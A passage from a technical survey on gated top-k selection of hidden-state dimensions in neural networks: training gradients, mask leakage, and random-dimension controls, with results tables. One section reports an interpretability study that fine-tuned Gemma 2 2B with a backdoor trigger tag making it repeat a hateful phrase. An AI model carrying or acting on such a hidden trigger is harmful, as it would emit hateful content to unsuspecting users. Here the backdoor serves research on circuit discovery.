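RMSNorm can also cancel the gate early in training, when the temperature is high. The mask then multiplies every dimension by nearly the same factor, and RMSNorm divides that factor out, so the scorer receives practically the whole hidden state until the temperature falls. Putting RMSNorm before the mask avoids this, but then it divides each kept number by a quantity that depends on all d dimensions.

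Finally, engineers can freeze the mask and continue training the scorer. This suits a built-in gate, because the scorer learns to work with exactly the k dimensions it will have. It is unsuitable for an after-the-fact gate, because retraining changes the model that the gate is supposed to explain. Even with a built-in gate, good accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence for the particular mask, because the scorer might have adapted to many other sets of dimensions instead.

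### How a soft mask leaks

Hardening a soft mask can change which document scores higher, because the soft mask lets through a little of the dimensions that the hard mask drops. Here are two soft masks for the toy scorer with k = 2, each followed by its hard version. The last column gives document A's lead over document B.

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
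| Share of A's lead, no mask | 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Soft mask P | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Hard version of P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Soft mask Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hard version of Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Hardening mask P makes almost no difference, because dimension 1 contributes most of A's lead and the hard mask keeps it. Mask Q has the same five values in a different order. With the soft version, A wins by 0.7 only because dimensions 1 and 4 add 1.4 to its lead. The hard version drops both dimensions, so B wins.

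More training would probably fix mask Q. Dimension 1 helps A the most, so the gradient would raise dimension 1's logit. But training could stop, or the temperature could get too low for useful gradients, before dimension 1 reaches the top two.

The scorer can also make up for small mask values with large weights. A dimension with a mask value of 0.1 and a weight of 20 contributes as much as one with a mask value of 1 and a weight of 2. Lowering the temperature doesn't rule this out, because the weight can grow as the mask value shrinks.

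In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) use the soft top-k operator of Struski and colleagues to select features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They note that even at low temperatures, the network can pass information through features whose mask values are tiny. They therefore switch to hard top-k selection for the final phase of training, so that the network learns to work without those features.

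### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator avoids the leak, because the scorer receives a hard mask from the start. The usual formula is

m = m_hard + m_soft − stop(m_soft),

where "stop" tells the training program to treat a quantity as a constant when it computes gradients. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel and the scorer receives m_hard. In the backward pass, m_hard and the stopped term have no gradient, so only m_soft counts. The gradient for gate logit φ_j is

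Σ_i (∂L/∂m_i) × (∂m_soft,i / ∂φ_j),

where L is the loss. The program computes the first factor with the hard mask in place and takes the second from the soft mask.

Uslu and colleagues compute the soft mask as m_soft,i = sigmoid(φ_i/τ). With the example logits and τ = 1, the slopes of the five sigmoids are 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. If training tries to increase A's lead over B in the toy scorer, the gradient used to update each logit is its slope multiplied by that dimension's share of the lead, which gives 0.42, −0.20, 0, 0.50 and 0.39. Dimension 4's logit rises fastest while dimension 2's falls, so after enough steps dimension 4 replaces dimension 2 in the hard mask, which becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), and A's lead grows from 3 to 6. The true gradient of the hard top-k rule would have been zero throughout.

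The straight-through estimator works well here because the lead is linear in the mask. In general it is biased, meaning its average over many random draws differs from the gradient of the average loss. Suppose a single gate keeps a dimension with probability p, and the loss is (m − 0.4)², where m is the mask value. The loss is 0.36 if the gate keeps the dimension (m = 1) and 0.16 if it drops it (m = 0). The average loss is therefore 0.16 + 0.2p, which is lowest when the gate always drops the dimension.

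The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss instead, which is 1.2 at m = 1 and −0.8 at m = 0. The average gradient is 1.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = 2p − 0.8, so the estimator pushes p up whenever it is below 0.4. Training settles at p = 0.4, where the average loss is 0.24 instead of 0.16. The slopes point towards a mask value of 0.4, which would be ideal, but a hard gate can only output 0 or 1.

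The estimator can also miss pairs of dimensions that help only when the scorer multiplies them together. If the current mask drops both, a small change to either one's mask value alone doesn't affect the score, so neither logit gets a gradient. Random noise helps by occasionally letting one of them through, which gives the other's logit a gradient.

How the code drops unselected nodes can also matter. The network of Uslu and colleagues deletes them after the mask, so at each step only the scores of selected nodes receive gradients from the loss. According to them, the gate still learns to rank all the nodes because the noise brings in different nodes at different steps, and because one small network scores every node, so an update based on some nodes changes the scores of the others. In a fixed gate with a separate logit for each hidden dimension, only the noise has this effect. Such a gate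 should therefore multiply dropped dimensions by zero during training instead of deleting them, so that their logits still receive a gradient.

### An unbiased alternative

Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, avoid a soft mask altogether. Their method draws a set S of k items without replacement, runs the model on those items alone, and records the loss. The gradient of the average loss is then the average, over draws, of

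(loss(S) − b) × ∇ log P(S) + ∇ loss(S),

where P(S) is the probability of drawing S, and b is the average loss on the other examples in the same batch.

The first term is a policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. The update makes a set more likely if it does better than b and less likely if it does worse. This requires only the value of the loss, not its slope with respect to the mask. Subtracting b reduces the noise. It adds no bias because the probabilities of all sets add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇ log P(S) zero.

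The second term is the supervised gradient. In their models, each selected item has a weight that depends on its score, and this term adjusts those weights. By itself it can't compare the selected items with the ones left out.

The policy gradient is unbiased but very noisy, so Gong and colleagues multiply it by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the exact gradient on average, and λ = 0 leaves only the supervised part. In their convergence bound, the error from bias scales with (1 − λ)², while the error from noise scales with λ² and shrinks as training gets longer. Longer training runs should therefore allow a larger λ.

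The experiments test the method on three kinds of selection. In the first, a synthetic problem, the model has to find the three vectors in a pool whose weighted sum is the target. In the second, a reranker picks three documents to help a frozen language model answer questions. In the third, a language model sends each token to three of many sub-networks called experts. The table compares the method with picking the top three without noise, and with noisy selection trained on the supervised gradient alone.

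| Task | Top 3, no noise | Supervised only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top vector correct, pool of 64 | 89.0% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| Top vector correct, pool of 512 | 0.6% | 11.9% | 47.6% |
| Natural Questions accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B, 32 documents | 35.0% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Perplexity, one layer of 128 experts (lower is better) | 85.8 | 74.4 | 71.8 |

The advantage was largest for large pools, which is encouraging for hidden states with thousands of dimensions, but accuracy on the synthetic problem still fell from 91% to 48% as the pool grew from 64 to 512.

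The best λ was always below 1, so the best-performing version was biased. With 128 experts, the fully unbiased gradient gave a perplexity 7 points worse than the best λ did, and worse than leaving out the policy part entirely. Gong and colleagues didn't compare their method with the plain straight-through estimator, so it isn't clear which would train a better gate.

They did compare the hybrid method with one that fills in a running average for each unselected item, much like replacing a dropped dimension with its mean. On the synthetic problem with 256 vectors, the running-average method found the top vector slightly more often than the hybrid method (68.6% against 66.8%). In the language models, it was no better than the hybrid method at any number of experts, and it was often worse than noise-free selection.

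If a gate on hidden dimensions uses a mask of ones and zeros, the kept dimensions have no adjustable weights. Once the set S of kept dimensions has been sampled, the loss no longer depends on the gate logits, so their supervised gradient is zero and only the noisy policy gradient remains. To use both gradients, the gate would have to give each kept dimension a learned weight.

Second, the method requires computing P(S), which means summing over every order in which the k dimensions could be drawn. There are six orders when k = 3 but 32! (about 10^35) when k = 32, a sum that ordinary Gumbel training avoids. A program can instead use the probability of the one order it drew, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier.

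### How much does hardening cost?

The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who argue that hard-concrete gates, the noisy yes/no gates of Louizos and colleagues, create a mismatch because the model trains with random masks but runs with a fixed one. They removed 20% of the attention heads and feed-forward neurons of LLaMA-7B and measured average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. The original model scored 66.0%, the model trained with noisy gates 60.0%, and the model trained without noise 61.7%.

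The noise-free version also had an extra loss term that pushed each gate towards fully open or fully closed, so the 1.8-point gain isn't due to the noise alone. Noise also makes gradients less reliable, which would hurt even if there were no mismatch. On a second model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, the gain was under 0.1 points.

Letting kept components have any positive mask value made a bigger difference, raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 61.7% to 63.9%. The gain probably depends on the scorer's weights being frozen, since a trainable scorer could rescale the kept components itself.

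Stępień and colleagues found a smaller effect from annealing. They trained sparse autoencoders on image embeddings with and without gradually lowering the temperature and the target number of features. The annealed versions reconstructed the embeddings slightly but consistently better.

Their other results suggest that soft training followed by a hard phase performs close to hard selection throughout. On image embeddings, with a dictionary of 4,096 features and a target of 140 active features, their autoencoder explained 93.5% of the variance and an ordinary top-k autoencoder explained 93.3%. On hidden states from the language model Gemma 2 2B, with a target of 80, theirs explained 87.4% and the ordinary one 88.2%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of hardening, because their autoencoder also decides how many features to use for each input. It used an average of 149 on the image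 embeddings and 74 on the hidden states, so part of each difference may come from the number of features.

In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) compared ways of computing the gradient while using a hard mask in every forward pass. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with adapters (small sets of added weights) that keep only the eight largest of 64 internal values for each token. The training data taught the model to follow instructions and to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a trigger tag appeared.

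| Gradient rule | Trigger worked (two runs) | Loss on normal text | Values never selected, out of 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gate: straight-through with a softmax | 96.6%, 99.2% | 1.149, 1.149 | 7, 4 |
| Hard mask: no gradient through the selection | 95.0%, 99.7% | 1.151, 1.148 | 5, 2 |
| Boundary surrogate: straight-through with a sigmoid centred on the cut-off | 94.2%, 99.2% | 1.148, 1.150 | 1, 1 |

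How often the trigger worked varied more between the two runs of each rule than between the rules. The boundary surrogate left the fewest values unused, but with only two runs per rule this could easily be chance.

A gate on hidden dimensions that uses separate logits still needs a soft gradient. With a plain hard mask, the logits would get no gradient, so training would never change them. These adapters rank the values themselves, so when training makes a selected value larger or smaller, it also changes that value's rank, and the selection can improve even with a plain hard mask.

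### What a hard mask guarantees

With a hard mask, the scorer receives only k numbers from the hidden state. For a given mask, changing the d − k dropped dimensions has no effect on any option's score.

When the mask is fixed, engineers can delete the parts of the network that it switches off, so nothing can leak from them. Huang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B, which then handled requests 1.36 times as fast with 20% of its components removed and 2.2 times as fast with half removed.

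The guarantee holds only if the hidden state has no other route to the output. The network of Uslu and colleagues has skip connections that carry every node's features around the selection step, so nodes that the gate drops can still affect the result. Dropped information can also reach the output when researchers put a masked vector back into the middle of a language model, because later layers receive information from other positions in the text through attention. Placing the gate directly before the scorer is the best way to avoid these other routes.

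Even there, each of the k numbers comes from earlier layers that read the whole input. Suppose those layers had already computed the toy documents' final scores, 19, 12 and 10, and stored them in a sixth dimension. A gate could keep only that dimension and rank the documents perfectly, but you couldn't learn from the mask why A won. Training a built-in gate together with the earlier layers might encourage this, since packing the answer into a few dimensions is a good way to lower the loss.

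An input-dependent gate weakens the guarantee further, because it usually computes its mask from all d dimensions. For example, a gate might keep dimensions 1 and 4 when dimension 5 is above 1, and otherwise keep 2 and 3. In document A, dimension 5 is 2, so the gate keeps dimensions 1 and 4, and A scores 5. If dimension 5 fell to 0, the gate would keep dimensions 2 and 3, and A would score 12. Dimension 5 therefore affects A's score even though the gate never passes it to the scorer.

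## How well do gated models choose with few dimensions?

Gated models usually choose about as well with 10% to 50% of their dimensions as with all of them. In a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, that leaves hundreds to explain. Some reports describe much smaller sets. One has 107 dimensions but comes from pruning on the test questions, and another has four but ranks options only slightly better than chance.

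The evidence comes mainly from five studies. In search, Zhang and colleagues shrink embeddings with a fixed gate, and Wu and colleagues compute a new mask for each query. *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (Cenacchi, 2026) puts a gate in front of a classifier. The other two select dimensions without a trained gate. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) prunes the input of a small probe that decides how long a language model should work on a question. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few dimensions to predict which next token is most likely to lead to a correct answer.

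| Study | Unit | Selection method | Kept | Result | With all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Embedding dimension | Gumbel-softmax, fixed | 128 of 3,072 | NDCG@10 of 0.841 (SciFact) | 0.886 |
| Wu and colleagues | Embedding dimension | Trained on relevance labels, per query | 1,229 of 4,096 | NDCG@10 of 0.631 (MS MARCO) | 0.536, or 0.593 with a trained adapter |
| Cenacchi | Dimension of the classifier's input | Hard-concrete gates | 12% | 93.0% accuracy | 93.3% |
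| Aviss | Hidden-state dimension | Greedy pruning | 107 of 5,376 | 117 of 198 questions right | 117 |
| Yang and colleagues | Dimension of a feed-forward layer's output | Correlation with the target | 4 of 2,048 | Pairwise AUC of 58.7% (chance is 50%) | Largest set tried was 256 |

### A fixed gate for search

SMEC, by Zhang and colleagues, repeatedly halves the number of dimensions in an embedding, using a Gumbel-softmax gate at each stage. Training moves to the next halving once the loss stops falling. The published formula is a single softmax, so its weights sum to 1, whereas the soft mask of a full top-k gate sums to k. SMEC also uses relevance labels to train a fully connected layer on top of the frozen embeddings.

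The main alternative to gating is Matryoshka training, which trains an embedding so that its first 128 dimensions, for example, also work on their own. It then cuts off the rest. The table gives NDCG@10 on five search collections for LLM2Vec, an encoder built from a language model.

| Collection | All 3,072, untrained | First 128, Matryoshka | 128, SMEC | 512, SMEC | All 3,072, SMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
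| SciFact | 0.787 | 0.826 | 0.841 | 0.879 | 0.886 |
| FiQA | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.521 | 0.540 | 0.551 |
| Quora | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.839 | 0.865 |
| NFCorpus | 0.389 | 0.364 | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.431 |
| SciDocs | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.264 |

With 128 dimensions, or 4% of the total, SMEC matches or beats the original embeddings on every collection, but the original embeddings had no training on these collections. Compared with embeddings that had the same training and kept every dimension, SMEC scores between 0.025 and 0.071 lower with 128 dimensions, and at most 0.026 lower with 512.

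The gate alone accounts for little of SMEC's advantage over truncation. In an ablation on eight collections, adding only the gate to Matryoshka training raised NDCG@10 from 0.453 to 0.458 at 128 dimensions, and by 0.004 to 0.006 at the other sizes. Training one halving at a time helped about twice as much. The full system, which also compares each embedding with similar ones from earlier batches, reached 0.485. This gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, so the gate may help more in combination with the other parts. The ablation didn't test the full system without the gate, which would show whether it does.

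This small gain is surprising because the gate and truncation keep very different dimensions. Zhang and colleagues measured each dimension's importance as the average percentage change in similarity scores when it was removed, using 10,000 examples. Of the 256 dimensions the gate kept, 84% were among the 256 most important, compared with 17% for truncation and 8% expected from random selection.

One possible reason is that training can move useful information into whichever dimensions the gate will keep. If so, which dimensions it keeps is partly an accident of training, and a different set could have held the same information.

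The importance measure is also flawed because it tracks changes in scores, not rankings. In the toy scorer, removing dimension 3 changes the three documents' scores by 60% on average, the most of any dimension, followed by dimension 2 at 34%. Yet a gate that kept only those two would rank document B first instead of A. A gate can therefore match this list without having selected the dimensions behind the choice.

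### A new mask for every query

A model can choose better with a gate than with the full embedding, because some dimensions favour the wrong document. In the toy scorer, dropping dimension 2 raises document A's lead from 7 to 8.

Wu and colleagues tested their input-dependent gate with seven encoders on three collections. Scores typically peaked when the gate kept 20% to 40% of the dimensions. Keeping more than 50% improved scores little or not at all, and in some cases lowered them slightly.

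The headline scores use the best of 50 values of k for each encoder and collection, picked on the test queries, which inflates the scores. With k fixed at 30%, the gate still beat the full embedding in 20 of the 21 combinations of encoder and collection. It beat the trained adapter, which uses every dimension, in 15 combinations, tied in one and lost in five.

Human labels account for more of the gain on some collections than on others. Wu and colleagues also trained the gate without human labels, using queries that a language model had written for each document. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches, the encoder GritLM scored 0.536 with its full embedding, 0.602 with the gate trained on generated queries and 0.626 with the gate trained on human labels. On SciFact the same three scores were 0.786, 0.790 and 0.902, so nearly all of the improvement depended on human labels.

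The size of k is the larger problem for reading the mask as an explanation. GritLM's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so keeping 30% of them leaves 1,229 numbers per query. A better gate probably wouldn't bring this down to a few dozen. When Wu and colleagues selected dimensions using each query's own relevance labels, which no deployed system would have, the gain still peaked at around 20% of the dimensions.

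### Selecting dimensions without training

The query gate builds on DIME (Dimension Importance Estimation), which Faggioli and colleagues introduced in 2024. DIME needs no training. It multiplies the query's embedding entry by entry with that of a document that is probably relevant, then keeps the dimensions with the largest products. The document can be a top result from a first search, or a language model can write one. A later version, Eclipse, also uses documents that are probably irrelevant and favours dimensions that separate the two groups. Wu and colleagues replaced these guesses about relevance with human labels.

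DIME has no built-in way to set k. D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of DIME* that k has often been tuned on the test queries because the usual test collections have no validation set. They derive a rule that sets k separately for each query.

They treat the query's embedding q as a noisy copy of what the user actually wants, θ:

q_i = θ_i + ε z_i,

where z_i is standard Gaussian noise and ε is its size. Keeping dimension i leaves an expected squared error of ε², from the noise. Dropping it, which sets it to zero, leaves an error of θ_i². It's therefore worth keeping a dimension only if θ_i² is larger than ε².

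Neither θ_i² nor ε² is known, but the document's embedding d helps to estimate both. If d is another copy of θ with independent noise, then q_i d_i equals θ_i² on average. Since q_i² equals θ_i² + ε² on average, the mean of q_i² − q_i d_i over all dimensions estimates ε². The rule keeps every dimension whose product q_i d_i is above that estimate.

For example, let q = (0.9, 0.3, −0.4) and d = (0.8, 0.4, 0.1). The products are 0.72, 0.12 and −0.04, and the noise estimate is 0.087, so the rule keeps the first two dimensions. It drops the third, even though the query's value there is larger in magnitude than in the second, because the document's value has the opposite sign.

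The independence assumption is doubtful when the document comes from a first search, since the search selects documents that resemble the query. The rule still works about as well as a tuned k. D'Erasmo and colleagues tested it on three encoders with 768 dimensions each, and its scores ranged from 2.5% below to 0.8% above the best of three fixed settings (40%, 60% and 80%). Most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

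It kept about half of the dimensions for the encoders Contriever and TAS-B, but 93% for ANCE. On one set of web searches, TAS-B scored 0.719 with all its dimensions, 0.738 when the document came from a first search, and 0.766 when a language model wrote the document. In the last case it kept 54% of the dimensions, but the score also depended on what the language model had learned about the topic.

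### A gate in front of a classifier

Cenacchi puts hard-concrete gates on the vector that a classifier reads just before it makes its choice. A penalty controls how many dimensions the gates keep. In the text experiment, the model classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing.

| Penalty | Dimensions kept | Accuracy | Calibration error |
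|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 93.3% | 0.024 |
| 0.0003 | 30% | 93.2% | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 12% | 93.0% | 0.017 |
| 0.003 | 6% | 92.2% | 0.026 |

Accuracy barely changes until the gate keeps fewer than about a tenth of the dimensions. The curves for two other tasks, predicting income from census records and sorting products into categories, have the same shape. Calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right, was lowest when the gate kept 12% of the dimensions.

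The figures are too imprecise for finer comparisons. In a separate ablation, a gate that kept 11.8% of the dimensions scored 93.6%, slightly better than a model with no gate (93.2%), but in the table the gated model does slightly worse. The paper also reports that the worst training run scored about 14% on the same film reviews. If that figure is an accuracy, as the paper defines it, it's hard to reconcile with an average of 93%.

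It's also unclear whether the gate's mask varies with the input. The text describes it that way, but the algorithm compares one learned logit per dimension with a threshold, which gives the same mask for every review.

Even taken at face value, 12% isn't small for this task. A choice between two options needs only one number, which the layers before the gate could learn to compute. How many dimensions the gate kept may depend more on the size of the penalty than on how many features determine a review's sentiment.

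### A hundred dimensions, or four

Aviss modified Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, so it can process each token up to four times. Extra passes correct some answers and make others wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the model answered 101 correctly with one pass. With the best number of passes for each question, it would have answered 121 correctly.

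After each pass, a small probe reads the 5,376-dimensional hidden state at layer 15 for the first token of the response and decides whether to stop. With the probe, the model answered 117 questions correctly. No correct answer became wrong because the probe let the model continue, but the probe stopped too early on four questions where more passes would have corrected the answer.

To find out which dimensions the probe needed, Aviss froze the probe and set some of its inputs to zero. Aviss first ranked all the dimensions by the size of the probe's weights and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that gave exactly the same result, which had 761 dimensions. Aviss then went through those 761, starting with the least important, and dropped each one if the result stayed the same without it. This left 107 dimensions, or 2% of the hidden state.

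The pruning used the test questions, removing a dimension only if the model still had the same 117 correct answers, no spoiled answers and four misses on GPQA-Diamond. Of the 198 questions, 121 had also supplied the probe's training data. The 107 dimensions are therefore enough for these questions but may not be enough for new ones. The set may also be larger than necessary, because a single changed answer was enough to keep a dimension.

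The intermediate results suggest that accuracy is sensitive to the number of dimensions kept. Keeping the top 761 gave 117 correct answers, but keeping the top 1,500 gave 99, fewer than with no probe. Some dimensions push the probe towards stopping and others push it away from stopping, so adding one group without the other can skew its decisions.

Aviss also tested whether the signal carries over to questions outside the training data. A probe on the full hidden state, retrained each time with one question left out, identified 29 of 48 cases where the model should stop. A simpler linear probe on the 107 dimensions identified 39. But the 107 dimensions had been selected using all 48 questions, so the questions weren't really new to the second probe. This probe also seems to favour stopping. Its reported significance level implies that it predicts "stop" about 53% of the time, compared with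 37% for the first probe.

Yang and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions to four on a harder prediction. They paused Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, partway through 500 mathematics problems and listed every possible next token with a probability of at least 1%. They sampled 128 continuations from each of these tokens and counted how many reached the right answer. They then used a linear probe to predict which tokens led to the right answer more often than the others available at the same point.

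The gate here simply ranks dimensions by how strongly their values correlate with success in the training data and keeps the top k. The best result came from the output of the feed-forward layer in block 9, the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. With four of its 2,048 dimensions, the probe reached a pairwise AUC of 58.7%. This means roughly that it put the better of two tokens first 59% of the time, counting only pairs whose success rates differed by at least eight percentage points. Four random dimensions gave 50.1%. On the hidden state itself, the best result was 56.6%, with 32 dimensions.

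These results are the best of more than 200 combinations of layer and k for each type of vector, so they probably overstate performance a little. Small sets of dimensions didn't always work best. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the best probe on feed-forward outputs used 256 dimensions, the most Yang and colleagues tried.

The selection was fairly stable, with dimension 432 among the four in 45 of 50 training runs, although those runs shared most of their data. But when Yang and colleagues kept the same four dimensions and refitted the probe at points where the model was less uncertain about the next token, its pairwise AUC fell to 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Two dimensions from block 17 did better, at 57.3%.

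The signal was still useful. In a further experiment, a probe on four dimensions from block 17 chose among the plausible next tokens at up to 64 uncertain points in each of 100 new solutions. The share of continuations that reached the right answer rose from 50.2% to 54.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random among the same tokens gave 51.8%.

However, the probe doesn't explain the model's own choices. The probability the model gave each token predicted success barely better than chance, with a pairwise AUC of 50.9%. The four dimensions therefore hold some information about which token would be better, but the model seems to make little use of it when choosing.

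### Did anyone check what the dimensions mean?

None of the five studies tested what any single kept dimension represents. Aviss reports that the 107 dimensions are spread across the hidden state, but does not establish whether they would carry the same signal on other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that each of their most frequently selected dimensions always correlated with success in the same direction. For example, a high value in dimension 432 consistently went with better tokens. This shows what the dimension predicts on these problems, but not which feature of the token it responds to.

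Wu and colleagues come closest to testing whether the masks are meaningful. They checked whether similar queries get similar masks, which they present as support for interpretability. With 512 dimensions kept, the correlation between the similarity of two queries and the Jaccard similarity of their masks ranged from 0.32 to 0.54, depending on the encoder and collection, so the gate's selections are not arbitrary.

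But the masks for typical queries overlap only slightly more than random masks would. When the gate kept 2,048 of 4,096 dimensions, the average Jaccard similarity between two queries' masks was between 0.34 and 0.37, compared with about 0.33 for two random halves. A person who worked out what the kept dimensions meant for one query would have to redo almost all of that work for the next.

SMEC is the only one of the five that applies a Gumbel-softmax gate to a language model's embeddings, but Zhang and colleagues did not test what the selected dimensions mean. Such a test would be harder for SMEC than for a gate on an unmodified hidden state, because SMEC's fully connected layer can mix the original dimensions.

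## Would other dimensions have done as well?

Randomly drawn dimensions usually do about as well as selected ones when the task is simple or k is in the hundreds. Learned selection has a clear advantage mainly when k is very small. Even then, two training runs can keep different dimensions and be equally accurate.

### Two dimensions out of 768

Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, trained BERT on eight language tasks, six of which require a choice between two options. For each text, the scorer's input was a single 768-dimensional hidden state from the last layer. After training, they drew sets of two or three dimensions at random, instead of training a gate to select them, and passed only those dimensions to the scorer without retraining it. They ranked the sets on validation data and measured the best ones on separate test data.

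| Task | Options | All 768 dimensions | Best pair | Best of 75 random triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 2 | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 2 | 90.1% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| QNLI: does a text answer a question? | 2 | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 2 | 77.9% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 2 | 67.5% | 65.3% | 62.1% |
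| MNLI: implies, contradicts or neither? | 3 | 83.2% | 75.1% | 71.2% |

The last column is the best evidence on uniqueness. About 75 million triples can be drawn from 768 dimensions, so 75 triples are one in a million. If such a small sample contains a triple that nearly matches the whole hidden state, good triples must be common. MNLI is the exception, perhaps because it has three options. Trying 752 triples raised its accuracy to 78.8%, still four points short.

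Training probably creates much of this redundancy. When Fukuhata and Kano froze BERT's layers and trained only two new layers on top, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.8% to 78.4%. Most of the learning therefore happens in BERT's layers, which seem to encode the answer in many dimensions.

The study also shows why testing dimensions by removing them one at a time can mislead. Fukuhata and Kano took the ten best triples for each task and removed each dimension in turn, and some removals caused large drops in performance. They then combined the five most important dimensions into pairs. On all tasks except MNLI and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, such pairs did about as well as all 768 dimensions. Some of the possible pairs have no dimension in common, so a dimension can be essential to one set and absent from another that does equally well.

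### Removing dimensions at random

Text embeddings used for search and classification also contain redundant information. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six text encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks. They removed half of the dimensions at random, repeating this with ten different halves. On average, the encoders retained 95% to 98% of their classification score. For retrieval, one encoder retained 87% and the other five at least 94%. Which half they removed made little difference.

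Part of the reason may be that a document's score is a sum over dimensions. A random half of the terms adds up to roughly half of the total for every document, so the order changes little. This holds only if the best document's lead is spread over many dimensions.

Takeshita and colleagues first suspected that the dimensions duplicated one another. They trained encoders and found that correlations between dimensions weakened over the course of training, but half-size embeddings still retained the same share of the full score. They then removed one dimension at a time and found that many removals improved the average score. In the encoder E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 dimensions had this effect on the classification tasks. Removing a random half therefore removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones.

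Each of those 430 dimensions changed the average score by less than 0.001, so little can be concluded from any one of them. But together they matter. When Takeshita and colleagues removed only the useful dimensions, retrieval scores fell much faster than when dimensions were removed at random. It is therefore easy to choose a bad set deliberately, even though a random set is usually fine.

Removing half the dimensions of the last hidden state affected two language models differently on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 70.9% instead of 71.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.1% to about 58%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, both models fell from about 76% to below 5%. A written solution involves hundreds of token choices, and a few wrong ones can ruin it, so half the dimensions may be enough for a single choice but not for a long answer.

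Some embeddings still work well after far larger cuts. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied encoders that receive an instruction along with the text, such as a request to classify its sentiment. They kept only the first few dimensions and trained a new classifier on them. gte-Qwen2 classified texts almost as well with eight dimensions as with all 3,584. With two dimensions it scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.7 that E5-large reached with all 1,024 of its own. Keeping random dimensions instead of the first ones gave similar results.

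Retrieval needs more dimensions. With 512, gte-Qwen2 lost about 1.5 points, and smaller embeddings did steadily worse. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated the embeddings' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to describe where they lie. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 22 with classification prompts and 32 with search-query prompts, compared with the full embedding's 3,584 dimensions.

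Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, also stored each number with fewer bits. With 0.01% of the original storage, about 11 bits per text, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 6% of its retrieval score. For this result they used directions that mix all the original dimensions, so it doesn't identify any particular dimension as important.

When k is large, even training an embedding for truncation brings little benefit. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) tested whether Matryoshka training makes truncated embeddings better. They trained five language models as encoders, each with and without it, and then cut off the last dimensions. The ordinary encoders did better until about 80% of the dimensions were gone, and the Matryoshka encoders did better after that.

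### The random-k control

Anyone who presents a mask as an explanation should therefore at least compare it with random masks of the same size. Without this comparison, good accuracy with k dimensions may only mean that the hidden state is redundant. In the toy scorer, nine of the ten possible pairs of dimensions rank document A first, so a gate with k = 2 that also ranks A first gives almost no evidence that its pair explains the ranking.

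To run the control, a researcher draws many sets of k dimensions, say 250, from the same hidden state and trains the scorer on each set exactly as on the gate's set. If none of the 250 does as well, the gate's set is probably special, because a set drawn at random would come first out of 251 only 0.4% of the time. If 100 of them do as well, the gate's set is one of many good ones. Yang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, testing their four dimensions against four random ones.

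Comparing a trained gate with the average random set favors the gate, because the gate in effect tries many sets during training. It is fairer to compare it with the best of many random sets, selected on validation data. On QNLI, the best of 75 random sets of three dimensions scored within one point of all 768 dimensions, so a trained gate would have had almost no room to do better.

### Where selection beats chance

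Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ran the control at several sizes. They ranked feed-forward neurons, rather than hidden-state dimensions, by how much each neuron's average contribution differed between true and false answers. A linear probe then used the top-ranked neurons to predict whether a language model was about to give a false answer.

The table compares sets of about 4,000 neurons in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random false answer as riskier than a random true one.

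| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked, but with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
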